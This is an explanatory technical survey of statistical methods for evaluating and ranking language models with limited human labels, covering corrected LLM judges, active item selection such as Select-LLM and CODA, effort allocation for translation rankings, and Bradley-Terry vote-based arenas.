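A judge has to be more accurate to help evaluate a better model. For example, a judge that agrees with people 91% of the time is very useful for testing a model that scores 60%, but it doesn't help with a model that scores 90% if the judge's scores are given full weight.

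Another way to correct a judge is to estimate how often it passes good answers and bad ones. If it passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and it passes 69% of a model's answers overall, the model's true score is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 70%. Dividing by 0.7 magnifies any noise in the 69%, and the magnification grows as the judge's two pass rates get closer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) maps the conditions under which a corrected judge has less variance than human grading alone, which also depend on the judge's accuracy and the model's true score.

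A tester who doesn't know how good the judge is can use the data to decide how much weight to give its scores. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, NeurIPS 2025) presents a method for this called R-AutoEval+. It runs several values of the weight λ, from 0 to 1, side by side. As each human label arrives, it relies more on the values that have produced the strongest evidence so far.

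The first two columns of the table come from a simulation in which a model fails 10% of the time and the judge makes random mistakes. The last column comes from the 1 − ρ² formula and assumes an unlimited supply of judge grades.

| How often the judge is right | Weight the method settled on | Most variance the judge could remove |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 0.9 | 90% |
| 90% | about 0.5 | 39% |
| 70% | about 0 | 6% |

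The judge that is right 90% of the time would be slightly harmful at full weight but is useful at half weight.

Park and colleagues then used the method to choose the smallest compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that lost no more than 10% in performance. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, either at full precision or compressed. With the better judges, R-AutoEval+ could certify smaller models than was possible with human labels alone, and with the most heavily compressed judge it did about as well. Using the judge's grades without correction led to choosing models that exceeded the 10% limit, and by more as the judge got worse.

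Park and colleagues also used it to choose how much reasoning a model should do. In all these cases, the goal is to find the cheapest option that meets a target. This is easier than finding the best option because the tester compares each candidate with a fixed threshold.

### Finding the best model with a judge and a few human labels

A judge that scores every model 5 points too high doesn't change their ranking. But a judge that favors some models over others, for example by preferring its own outputs, can change it. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no number of judge grades can solve this problem without human labels.

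The proof uses two models, each of which the judge passes half the time. People score the first model's answers 1.0 when the judge passes them and 0.2 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.6. They score the second model's answers 0.8 when the judge passes them and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.4. If the two models swapped places, the judge's grades would look the same, so any rule that picks the better model from those grades alone must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

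Their algorithm, PP-LUCB, combines corrected judge grades with a bandit algorithm:

1. Find the model with the highest estimated score and its strongest challenger, the other model with the highest upper confidence limit.
2. Run both on a new item and have the judge grade the answers.
3. Send each answer to a person with a certain probability, which is higher for the kinds of answers that the judge tends to get wrong.
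4. Divide each difference between the human and judge grades by that probability, and update the estimates.
5. Stop when the leader's lower confidence limit is above every other model's upper limit.

The division in step 4 is necessary because the human checks aren't a random sample. Suppose a judge passes 80 of 100 answers. People check all 20 failures and find that 10 were good. They also check 8 of the 80 passes and find that one was bad. Without weights, the average correction is (10 − 1) / 28, or +32 points, which gives an impossible score of 112%. But each checked pass represents ten passes, so the bad one counts as ten. The weighted correction is (10 − 10) / 100 = 0, and the score stays at 80%. The weighting works only if every kind of answer has some chance of being checked and the tester records that chance.

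Ao and colleagues tested the method in simulations with four models and a human label that cost 20 times as much as a judge grade. Focusing human checks on answers the judge had likely graded wrong cost 48% to 50% less than checking a random 10% of answers. In another simulation, checking every answer cost 10,500 units, checking a random 10% cost 1,603, and using a simpler rule to choose which answers to check cost 1,442.

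The saving over checking everything is large, but the 10,500 appears to be the cost of a preset number of answers, and a human-only method that stopped early might have cost much less. They also report that the judge alone never found the best model. That is hard to explain, since they gave the judge the same bias towards all four models, which should not change their ranking, so the proof is better evidence against relying on a judge alone.

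A later version, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), adds a test on real data from MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which human experts compared the models' answers in pairs.

### The cost of more outputs

Developers often use human ratings only to check that a judge is good enough, and then discard them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues for keeping the human ratings as the measure of interest and using the judge's ratings to add precision. It also gives a way to calculate how many of each a study needs. With n human labels and N judge grades, the standard formula for the variance is

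σ² × [(1 − ρ²) / n + ρ² / N],

where σ² is the variance of the human grades.

Suppose a tester would need 400 human labels without a judge, and the correlation between judge and human grades is 0.7. Ao and colleagues use illustrative prices of $0.20 per human label and $0.01 per judge grade. At those prices, the 400 labels cost $80, while about 249 labels and 1,100 judge grades give the same precision for $61. Buying 4,000 judge grades would cut the number of labels to 215 but raise the total to $83.

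The tester must also generate 1,100 outputs instead of 400. For short answers from a cheap model, the extra 700 cost very little. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per evaluation, they would cost almost $1,300 and save $19 on grading. A judge is therefore worth using when outputs are cheap or already exist, but not when each one requires a long agent run.

A judge can also give the same output different grades on different calls, so testers often ask it several times and average the grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton) describes a method that makes more calls for the outputs whose grades vary most. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, the largest error in the estimated grades was smaller with this method than when every output got the same number of calls. Extra calls make the judge more consistent, but they can't correct a bias that all its grades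 share.

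## Which items should be labelled when labels are the main expense?

Some tasks have no answer key and no judge model that is good enough, so experts have to write the correct answers. Suppose a hospital wants to choose among 20 models for answering questions about patient records. Running all 20 on 1,000 questions may cost a few hundred dollars. If a doctor needs ten minutes to write each reference answer, writing all 1,000 takes about 167 hours. The hospital can save far more by labelling fewer questions than by running fewer models.

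The models' answers exist before anyone writes a label, and a tester can use them to decide which labels to pay for.

### Items on which the models agree

If two models give the same answer to 880 of the 1,000 items in a pool, those 880 add the same number of points to both scores, whatever the right answers are. Labelling only the other 120 is therefore enough to show which model scores higher on the whole pool. A tester who picks items at random needs about eight labels, on average, to find one of those 120.

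Random labelling wastes more labels when the candidates are similar, because they disagree on fewer items. Labelling the items they disagree on can therefore help most with pools of similar candidates, where early elimination is least effective.

The useful items to label are those on which the models that could still be the best disagree. Disagreement among any of the models is a poor guide, because 20 models rarely all agree. If 19 models give one answer and the weakest model gives another, the label will probably only confirm that the weakest model is weak.

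### How Select-LLM chooses an item

The early version of Select-LLM in *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) used a judge's verdicts as labels. For each item, the judge compared every candidate's answer with that of one baseline model. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, labelling one item for 68 candidates therefore took about 67 verdicts. The 2026 revision scores all the candidates against one reference answer per item. It avoids judges because they can be manipulated, have systematic biases and sometimes give contradictory verdicts.

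Select-LLM gives each candidate a probability of being the best, and they all start equal. After each label, it updates them:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(s/τ)

Here s is the similarity between the candidate's answer and the reference answer. For a question with one right answer, s is 1 or 0. For a summary or a translation, it measures how much the two texts overlap. The temperature τ controls how strongly one label changes the probabilities. The program then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Because the exponentials multiply, a candidate's probability depends only on its total score so far.

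Entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, measures the uncertainty about which model is best and is zero when one model has all the probability. An item's information gain is the current entropy minus the expected entropy after labelling it. Ideally, the tester would label the item with the largest information gain, update the probabilities and repeat.

For free text, this calculation would require averaging over every reference answer an expert might write. Durmazkeser and colleagues remove that step with three approximations:

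1. The formula for information gain contains a term of the form x log x, where x compares how likely one model makes a reference answer with how likely all the models together make it. They replace this term with a quadratic curve that fits well near x = 1. The formula then becomes a sum over pairs of models.
2. They replace the exponential in the update rule with a straight line. Differences in probability then become differences in similarity scores.
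3. They treat each answer as a vector of length 1, with similarity as the dot product of two vectors, and assume that the possible reference answers spread evenly in all directions. The reference answer then drops out of the formula, leaving only the similarity between the two models' answers.

The final rule is to label the item with the lowest value of

Σⱼ Σₖ Pⱼ Pₖ s(answerⱼ, answerₖ).

This is the expected similarity between the answers of two models drawn at random according to their probabilities. An item on which all models agree scores 1, the maximum, so it ranks last for labelling.

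Durmazkeser and colleagues checked the rule on artificial answers, each a list of eight zeros and ones, for which they could calculate the information gain exactly. Out of 100 items, the rule picked the most informative one in 84% to 100% of trials, depending on the number of models and their probabilities. It picked one of the top five at least 99.9% of the time. These artificial answers were random and unrelated to each other, unlike the answers of real models.

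### One step by hand

Suppose τ is 1 and models A, B and C have answered three, three and one of the labelled items correctly. Their weights are e³, e³ and e¹, or 20.1, 20.1 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 46.8%, 46.8% and 6.3%. Two arithmetic items remain:

| | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 0.937² + 0.063² = 0.88 |
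| Item 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0.532² + 0.468² = 0.50 |

The models disagree on both items, but a label for item 1 would leave the two leaders, A and B, tied whatever the correct answer is. Select-LLM therefore picks item 2, which A and B answer differently. If the correct answer is 9, B's probability rises to 70.5%, while A's falls to 25.9% and C's to 3.5%.

The exact information gain leads to the same choice. If the two answers in the table are the only possible ones for each item, labelling item 2 gains 0.16 bits and labelling item 1 gains 0.04, a ratio of about four. The approximate rule gives nearly the same ratio, with an expected disagreement (1 minus the similarity) of 0.50 for item 2 and 0.12 for item 1.

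### Setting the temperature without labels

The probabilities depend heavily on the temperature. After the step above, B has four points, A has three and C has one. B's probability is then 48% at a temperature of 3, 71% at 1, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. The program commits to the early leader when the temperature is low and learns slowly when it is high.

Durmazkeser and colleagues choose the temperature using provisional scores instead of true labels. They score each model's answers by their similarity to the other models' answers, run the whole selection procedure on these scores at 14 temperatures from 0.1 to 5, and keep the temperature that finds the provisional winner with the fewest labels. Most models may well be wrong on some items, but the provisional scores are used only to set the temperature.

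The search selected a temperature of 0.1 for six of the 23 datasets and 3 or 4 for five others. The method performed well over a broad range of temperatures, although on some datasets the temperature affected its performance with few labels. The check on artificial answers used a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the exponent s/τ can run from 0 to 10, and a straight line approximates an exponential poorly over that range, so the check provides little evidence about the lowest temperatures.

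The search is designed to identify the best model quickly, not to estimate probabilities accurately. B's 71% therefore doesn't mean that B has a 71% chance of being the best model, and a tester can't safely stop as soon as some model passes 95%. Select-LLM has no stopping rule, so labelling continues until the budget runs out.

### How many labels it saved

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM in replay experiments on the published outputs of 156 models. They got 23 datasets from 15 collections by scoring some collections in two ways or splitting them by language. Each dataset had 8 to 31 candidate models, and each of its 1,000 trials used a random pool of 200 to 1,000 items.

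They compared Select-LLM with five other methods. One chose items at random, two chose items with a lot of disagreement regardless of which models were strong, and two chose items to reduce the noise in the estimated scores. Depending on the dataset, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels to find the best model than the best of the other methods. It also needed fewer labels to find a near-best model in 68 of 69 comparisons, which covered three tolerances for "near-best" on each dataset.

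The range is wide, and a tester can't know in advance where a new task will fall. At the upper end of the budget, though, even the worst case saves labels. Running every method on all 23 datasets took only 45 minutes on an ordinary computer, but computing time grows with the square of the number of candidate models, so a pool of 1,000 would take much longer.

The savings apply only to labels, and on some tasks the answers cost more than the labels. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per evaluation, the hospital's 20,000 answers would cost about $37,000, more than the doctor's time at $200 an hour.

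### Bad choices early in the budget

With few labels, Select-LLM can pick a much worse model than random labelling does. In the GSM8K trials described in the first section, its worst picks fell at least 14.4% short of the best model, compared with 2.4% for random labelling.

The third approximation may be part of the reason, because it leaves out the probability that any of the models is right. Suppose three models have equal probabilities. If they give three different answers to an item, its expected similarity is 0.33. If two of them agree, it is 0.56, so the rule selects the first item. But a mathematics problem has only one correct answer, and if all three models are wrong, the label doesn't change any probability.

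At the start, when weak models count as much as strong ones, the rule therefore tends to select very hard problems. Few models solve them, and a lucky answer can give a weak model the lead. The 30 candidates on GSM8K had average scores from 6% to 76%, so an unlucky start could lead a tester to choose a much weaker model. A tester with a very small budget would be safer choosing items at random, or at least the first ones.

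### Do chosen items bias the scores?

After the last label, Select-LLM returns the model with the highest plain average on the labelled items, which are not a fair sample of the pool. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that choosing the items a model is least certain about will probably make it look worse than it is, because those items are harder than average. Items on which good models disagree are likely to be hard too. The winner's average is therefore a poor estimate of its score on the whole pool, and a tester who wants to report that score also has to label some random items.

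The bias doesn't matter for choosing between two models if it lowers both scores equally. With three or more models, it can change the winner. Take a pool of 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Items | A correct | B correct | C correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 80 | 72 | 72 | 60 |
| A and B disagree | 20 | 11 | 9 | 14 |
| Whole pool | 100 | 83 | 81 | 74 |

If A and B look like the leaders, the most informative items are the 20 on which they disagree. On those, C gets 70%, A 55% and B 45%, so the worst model overall scores highest. Select-LLM can recover, because as C's probability of being the best model rises, it selects items on which C disagrees with A and B. That takes more labels, and the budget may run out before it recovers.

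Weights can correct this bias, as they do for PP-LUCB's human checks. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced an estimator called LURE, which gives a smaller weight to items that were more likely to be chosen. If the pool has N items, the budget is M labels and the tester picks the m-th item with probability q, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

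When 100 of 1,000 items are labelled, the first item picked gets a weight of about 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under uniform random choice, and 1.9 if it was half as likely. If every item is equally likely to be picked, all the weights are 1.

Like PULSE's correction, LURE works only if every remaining item has some chance of being picked. It therefore doesn't work with Select-LLM, which always picks the item with the lowest expected similarity.

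### Active testing of a single model

LURE's main use in evaluation is active testing, which measures one model's score with few labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The method uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct answers. It is more likely to select items for labelling when the surrogate's predictions suggest that the tested model will do badly on them, and it then corrects the average with LURE weights.

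The best items to label for measuring a model's score differ from the best items for choosing between models. If two candidates are both likely to fail an item and give the same answer, labelling it helps measure either one's score but doesn't help choose between them.

On four text classification datasets, Berrada and colleagues reduced the error of the estimated loss by 32% on average compared with random labelling. This is squared error, so random labelling would need about 50% more labels to match it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. Unlike Select-LLM, their method could also choose items without the tested model's answers, so the tester had to run that model only on the labelled items.

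The method failed in one case, on the movie review dataset SST-2, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate for a model of the same size. Incorrect labels caused the failure. Of the 45 items on which the tested model did worst, 75% were mislabelled, and removing such items solved the problem. Select-LLM also treats every label as correct. Good models are likely to disagree on ambiguous questions, so a rule that favours disagreement may select many of the items with the least reliable labels.

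*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) compares a plain average of actively chosen items with weighted averages of the same items. It finds that the plain average is biased, which confirms that the weighting is needed.

### Earlier methods for choosing classifiers

Select-LLM grew out of work on classifiers, models that assign each item to one of a fixed set of classes. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Gürel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Model Picker for items that arrive one at a time, when the tester must decide at once whether to pay for each label.

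For each possible correct answer, Model Picker adds up the probabilities of the models that would be wrong to get a total, w, and calculates w × (1 − w). It asks for a label with a chance equal to the largest of these values, subject to a minimum that falls over time. In the earlier example, the chance is about 25% for item 2 and 6% for item 1. If all the models agree, the chance is zero. When an item has exactly two different answers, Select-LLM's expected similarity is 1 − 2w(1 − w), so the two methods rank such items in the same order.

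Model Picker corrects for labelling some items with higher probability than others. An error on an item that had a 25% chance of being labelled counts as four errors, so the estimated number of errors is right on average. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, it found the best of 102 classifiers with 90% probability after labelling 13% of the items. *Which LLM to pick?* studies the same setting with language models and a stream of items. One of its baselines requests a label only when the models' answers differ by more than a small threshold.

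*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduced Model Selector, the most direct forerunner of Select-LLM. Like Select-LLM, it works on a complete pool of items. Its only setting, ε, is the assumed error rate of the best model. Each correct answer multiplies a model's probability by (1 − ε)/ε relative to a model that got the item wrong. Select-LLM's update does the same for right-or-wrong questions, and a temperature of 1 corresponds to an ε of about 27%.

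Setting ε higher than a model's error rate worked better than setting it equal to that rate. If ε is 10% for a model that is 90% accurate, each correct answer multiplies the probability by nine, and the method settles on a model too early. Okanovic and colleagues chose ε using a fake answer key made from the models' most common predictions, and their choice was within 0.01 of the value that the real labels would have given.

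Across 18 sets of classifiers, Model Selector needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest rival method to find the best classifier. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, it needed 48% to 72% fewer labels to find a near-best model in a group of accurate classifiers, and 21% to 26% fewer in a less accurate group. This fits the idea that choosing which items to label helps most when the candidates usually agree. On Drift, where the classifiers' training data differed sharply from the test data, Model Selector needed 8% to 24% more labels than the best rival.

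### CODA and the value of consensus

Model Selector treats every mistake alike. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, present CODA, which also records what kinds of mistakes each classifier makes:

1. Add up all the classifiers' predictions for each item to get a consensus answer.
2. Compare each classifier with the consensus to estimate how often it gives each answer to items of each true class.
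3. Use these estimates to calculate each classifier's probability of being the best.
4. Label the item with the largest information gain, which CODA can calculate directly because there are only a few possible classes.
5. Update the estimates for the item's true class, and repeat from step 3.

If a classifier calls one toxic comment harmless, CODA lowers its estimate of the classifier's accuracy on toxic comments, which changes the classifier's expected results on many unlabelled items. This approach doesn't apply to free-text answers, which have no fixed classes.

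Kay and colleagues compared six methods on 26 tasks. After each label, they measured the gap between the best model and each method's current pick, and they added up these gaps over the first 100 labels. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method had a smaller total than labelling randomly chosen items.

| Method | Weights the scores to correct for chosen items | Better than random labelling |
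|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (most disagreement) | no | 12 of 26 |
| VMA (least noise in score differences) | yes | 12 of 26 |
| Active testing, adapted to many models | yes | 16 of 26 |
| Model Selector | no | 18 of 26 |
| CODA | no | 22 of 26 |

The two methods that correct the bias did worse than Model Selector and CODA, which don't correct it. Kay and colleagues explain that weighted estimates are very noisy when there are few labels. This noise can do more harm than the bias. Disagreement alone is also a weak basis for choosing items to label, since uncertainty sampling did worse than random labelling on more than half of the tasks.

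CODA had the best result of the six methods on 18 tasks, and more than half the time it found a classifier within 1% of the best with fewer than 25 labels. But its failures were severe. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, its total shortfall was six times that of random labelling. Most of CoLA's sentences belong to one class, but CODA estimated a more even balance and chose a classifier that gives every sentence the same answer. A few dozen random labels would have shown the imbalance.

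## How can many models be ranked, not just the best one found?

CODA and Select-LLM are methods for finding the single best model. A tester who wants a shortlist or a full ranking needs more evidence, often many times as much.

### What an order costs

Suppose eight models have true scores of 80%, 75%, 74%, 70%, 69%, 65%, 64% and 60%. To find the best one, the tester has to show that it beats the other seven, the closest of which is 5 points behind. To rank all eight, the tester must also separate 75% from 74%, 70% from 69% and 65% from 64%. By Miller's formula, separating 75% from 74% takes about 30,000 items per model if the models answer different items.

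The difficulty measure H1 extends to these goals. Each model still adds 1/gap², but the gap that counts depends on the goal:

| Goal | Gap that counts for each model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | distance to the best (for the best itself, to the runner-up) | 1,400 |
| Top three | distance to the nearest model on the other side of the cutoff | 2,400 |
| Top two | distance to the nearest model on the other side of the cutoff | 21,200 |
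| Full order | distance to the nearest neighbor | 61,000 |

By this rough measure, ranking all the models is about 45 times as hard as finding the best one. Finding the top two is almost nine times as hard as finding the top three, because the second and third models are 1 point apart, while the third and fourth are 4 points apart. A tester who wants a shortlist can therefore avoid many evaluations by letting its length vary and ending it at a wide gap. Bandit algorithms such as LUCB, which PP-LUCB builds on, find a top-k list by repeatedly testing the weakest model in the provisional list and the strongest one outside it.

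### Spending more on the ranks that matter

Many testers want a ranking of models but care most about its top. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) study this goal for machine translation, where people score each translation directly.

They measure success with a weighted version of Kendall's τ. The ordinary τ counts every pair of models equally. The weighted version multiplies each pair by the importance w of both models:

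weighted τ = Σ wᵢwⱼ × (1 if the pair is in the right order, −1 if not) / Σ wᵢwⱼ

In the main experiments, a model's importance is 1/rank². With four models, the importances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Swapping the bottom two models lowers the weighted τ from 1 to 0.97, while swapping the top two lowers it to −0.05. The ordinary τ is 0.67 after either swap.

Zouhar and colleagues prove that a tester should give each model a number of evaluations proportional to the square root of its importance, wᵢ. After nᵢ evaluations, the variance of model i's average is σ²/nᵢ, and the tester wants to minimize the weighted total Σ wᵢσ²/nᵢ. One more evaluation of model i reduces this total by about wᵢσ²/nᵢ². If that reduction is larger for one model than for another, moving an evaluation from the second to the first lowers the total. The best split therefore makes the reductions equal, which happens when nᵢ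 is proportional to √wᵢ.

When a model's importance is 1/rank², its number of evaluations is proportional to 1/rank. With 15 models and 1,500 evaluations, the top model gets about 450, the second 225, the fifth 90 and the last 30. If every rank matters equally, an equal split of 100 evaluations per model is best.

The theorem minimizes the uncertainty of the scores as a stand-in for ranking mistakes. It doesn't account for the gaps between scores, so the leader gets the most evaluations even when it is 10 points ahead. The theorem also assumes that all models' scores are equally noisy, but in the translation data the better models' scores were somewhat less noisy.

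A tester doesn't know the true ranks in advance, so the method, rank-based sampling, estimates them along the way:

1. Evaluate every model on the same five items.
2. Rank the models by their averages so far.
3. Pick a model at random, with probability proportional to 1/rank, and evaluate it on the next item in a shared list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Every model always has some chance of being evaluated next, so a good model that scores poorly at first by chance can still recover, whereas successive rejects never returns to a model it has dropped. The tester can also continue if more money becomes available.

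Zouhar and colleagues also propose confusion minimization, which does account for gaps between models and unequal noise. It estimates the probability that each pair of models is in the right order, weights the pairs by importance, and evaluates one more item on the model where doing so would raise the weighted probabilities most.

### Results on translation data

The replay experiments used 37 rating campaigns held between 2023 and 2025 at WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Each campaign covered one language pair in one year, with 15 models and 570 items on average. Together they contain 290,000 human evaluations. The figures below are averages over many budgets and 100 random repetitions.

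| Method | Weighted τ | Ordinary τ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Successive halving | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| Confusion minimization | 0.950 | 0.881 |
| Rank-based sampling | 0.951 | 0.885 |

Rank-based sampling closed about a third of the gap between equal effort's weighted score and a perfect one. The figures are averages over many budgets, so they don't show how many evaluations the method saved.

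On the ordinary τ, rank-based sampling did slightly worse than equal effort. It evaluated the top models more by evaluating lower models less, which made the order of the lower models less certain. Of the methods in the table, only the upper confidence bound rule beat equal effort on both measures, and its lead on the ordinary τ was tiny. These methods are therefore unlikely to help much when the whole order needs to be right.

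A better rule for choosing models may not help much either. Zouhar and colleagues built a comparison method that used the true ranking to choose the most helpful model at each step, and it also averaged 0.951. A better allocation might exist, since this method optimized only one step ahead. But they prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard even when every score is known, so no known method does it quickly in general.

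The gain was larger in simulations with 50 models and 500 right-or-wrong items, where rank-based sampling scored 0.979 and equal effort scored 0.938. A longer list has more low-ranked models whose evaluations can be reassigned to other models.

### When models answer items of unequal difficulty

Under rank-based sampling, all models work through the same list of items, but strong models get further down it. If the list runs from easy to hard, weak models answer only easy items:

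| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.8 | not tested | not tested | 0.80 |

B has the higher average although it did worse on both items they share. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by assuming that each score is the sum of a model's quality, an item's easiness and random noise. Fitting this to the table gives B a quality 0.1 lower than A's, so B's predicted scores on items 3 and 4 are both 0.4 and its adjusted average is 0.60.

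They tested the correction by sorting the items in several ways. Here are the weighted τ values:

| Method | Random order | Easy first | Easy first, adjusted | Hard first per minute of rating, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 0.924 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.942 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.749 | 0.912 | 0.956 |
| Rank-based sampling | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.903 | 0.962 |

With easy items first, successive rejects fell from 0.949 to 0.749 because the models it dropped early kept high averages from easy items, while the survivors' averages fell as they reached hard ones. The adjustment raised it to 0.912. Equal effort doesn't have this bias, since every model answers the same items, but it still fell to 0.873, probably because easy items separate translation models poorly.

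The last column shows that a good item order can also help. Zouhar and colleagues started with items that were hard relative to the time a person needed to rate them, estimating difficulty from automatic quality scores. Compared with equal effort, this order added 0.018, rank-based sampling in random order added 0.027, and the two combined added 0.038.

The adjustment fills empty cells with predictions but doesn't correct for their errors. That approach did badly in the PULSE experiments, which compared very different models on mixed questions. It may be safer here because all the models did the same task.

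The organizers of WMT's 2026 general translation task have adopted dynamic sampling for their live human evaluation. Raters may become stricter as the sampling shifts toward strong models and the translations improve, which would lower the scores of the models they rate most at the end. A replay can't reveal this effect, and Zouhar and colleagues leave the problem to the design of rating instructions.

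### Turning votes into scores

People often find it easier to say which of two poems or pieces of advice is better than to score each one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website built on such comparisons. A user types a question, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. With 100 models there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so collecting 30 votes per pair takes 148,500 votes. Even with 30 votes, the standard error of a pair's win rate is about 9 percentage points.

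The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

This is the item response formula with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Only the differences between strengths matter, so 100 models need 99 numbers instead of a separate win rate for each of the 4,950 pairs.

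The ranking model uses votes on one pair to help estimate results for other pairs. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each. The ranking model multiplies them to get 2.25 to 1, so A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale. The chance that model i, rated Rᵢ, beats model j, rated Rⱼ, is 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)), and one unit of θ is about 174 Elo points. The table shows how many direct votes it takes to establish that one model is stronger than another, using the sample size formula from the first section.

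| Gap in Elo points | Stronger model's win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |

For two models of similar strength, the Elo difference estimated from 30 direct votes has a standard error of about 63 points. If all 100 models are about equally strong, pooling all 148,500 votes in a Bradley-Terry model reduces the standard error to about 9 points. Two neighboring models 10 points apart would still be ranked in the wrong order about 13% of the time.

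In its older sense, Elo is a rule that updates two ratings after each match. If both models start at 1,000 and the winner of an even match gains 16 points, then A has 1,016 and B has 984 after A wins. If B wins the rematch, it gains 17.5 points because it had the lower rating, which puts B at 1,001.5 and A at 998.5. Each model has won once, but B is ahead because it won last. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, avoid this instability by fitting all the votes at once, and also allow for voters who differ in ability.

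Many votes are ties. A common shortcut counts a tie as half a win for each model. The Davidson model instead adds a term for ties, with a parameter ν. The chance of a tie between two equally strong models is ν / (2 + ν), so a tie rate of 27.5%, roughly that of Chatbot Arena, corresponds to a ν of about 0.76.

### Choosing which models meet

As with items in adaptive testing, a vote gives the most information when the result is uncertain, so matches between models of similar strength are the most useful. A platform that used only these matches would still measure some models much more precisely than others, so it also has to balance votes across models.

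Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, choose each match to reduce uncertainty about all the models' strengths together. One version picks the pair of models that most reduces the sum of the strengths' variances (A-optimality). The other maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the joint region of plausible strengths (D-optimality). They report that their method gains more information per vote than existing approaches on both simulated and real data.

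Chatbot Arena's own rules have changed over time. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, describe a 2024 rule that weights each pair by

√(p(1 − p)/n) − √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)),

where p is the first model's win rate and n is the number of votes on that pair so far. This is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the standard error of the win rate. An even pair with 10 votes gets about 30 times the weight of an even pair with 100. In their simulations, the rule spread votes almost equally.

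They also tested a variant of a 2025 rule that favors the top of the ranking. Each model in the top 30% has three times the weight of each lower model, so a match between two top models is nine times as likely as a match between two lower ones. With ten models, the three pairs formed by the top three models get 24% of the votes, compared with 7% under an equal split.

Zouhar and colleagues warn that unequal sampling can also help developers game a public leaderboard through private testing, and they call for full transparency. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 Elo points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score is about 15 points too high, unless the platform measures the released model with fresh votes. Chatbot Arena's operators responded to criticism of their testing policy by writing that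 all developers can test models before release, that large labs submit more models because they develop more, and that the policy has been public since March 2024.

### Sorting models with few votes

A sorting algorithm can rank models without comparing every pair. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, it doesn't need to compare A with C. Merge sort, a standard method, orders 100 models with at most 573 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 4,950.

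Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, use this to reduce the number of votes:

1. The sorting algorithm picks two models.
2. The program picks a prompt, both models answer it, and a person votes.
3. The program updates its evidence for each model and stops the comparison when one model's evidence is strong enough for a chosen error rate, such as 5%. The guarantee holds however often it checks.
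4. The sorting algorithm accepts the winner and picks the next pair.

The closer two models are, the more votes it takes to tell which is better. For an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 16 votes if the better model wins 80% of the time, 150 at 60%, 600 at 55% and 15,000 at 51%. Any sorting algorithm has to compare each pair of neighbors in the final order directly, so it can't avoid the comparisons that need the most votes.

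Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore allow different error rates for different pairs. They accept a higher risk of error when two models are nearly tied, because avoiding a mistake there takes many votes and a mistake barely harms the ranking. They can use a small pilot sample to estimate how close each pair is.

They also choose the prompts. Suppose one model wins 90% of the votes on half of the prompts and 30% on the other half, for an average of 60%. By their theory, a tester using random prompts would need about 150 votes. A tester who knew these win rates could use more of the prompts on which people clearly prefer one model, correct for the uneven choice, and need about 110.

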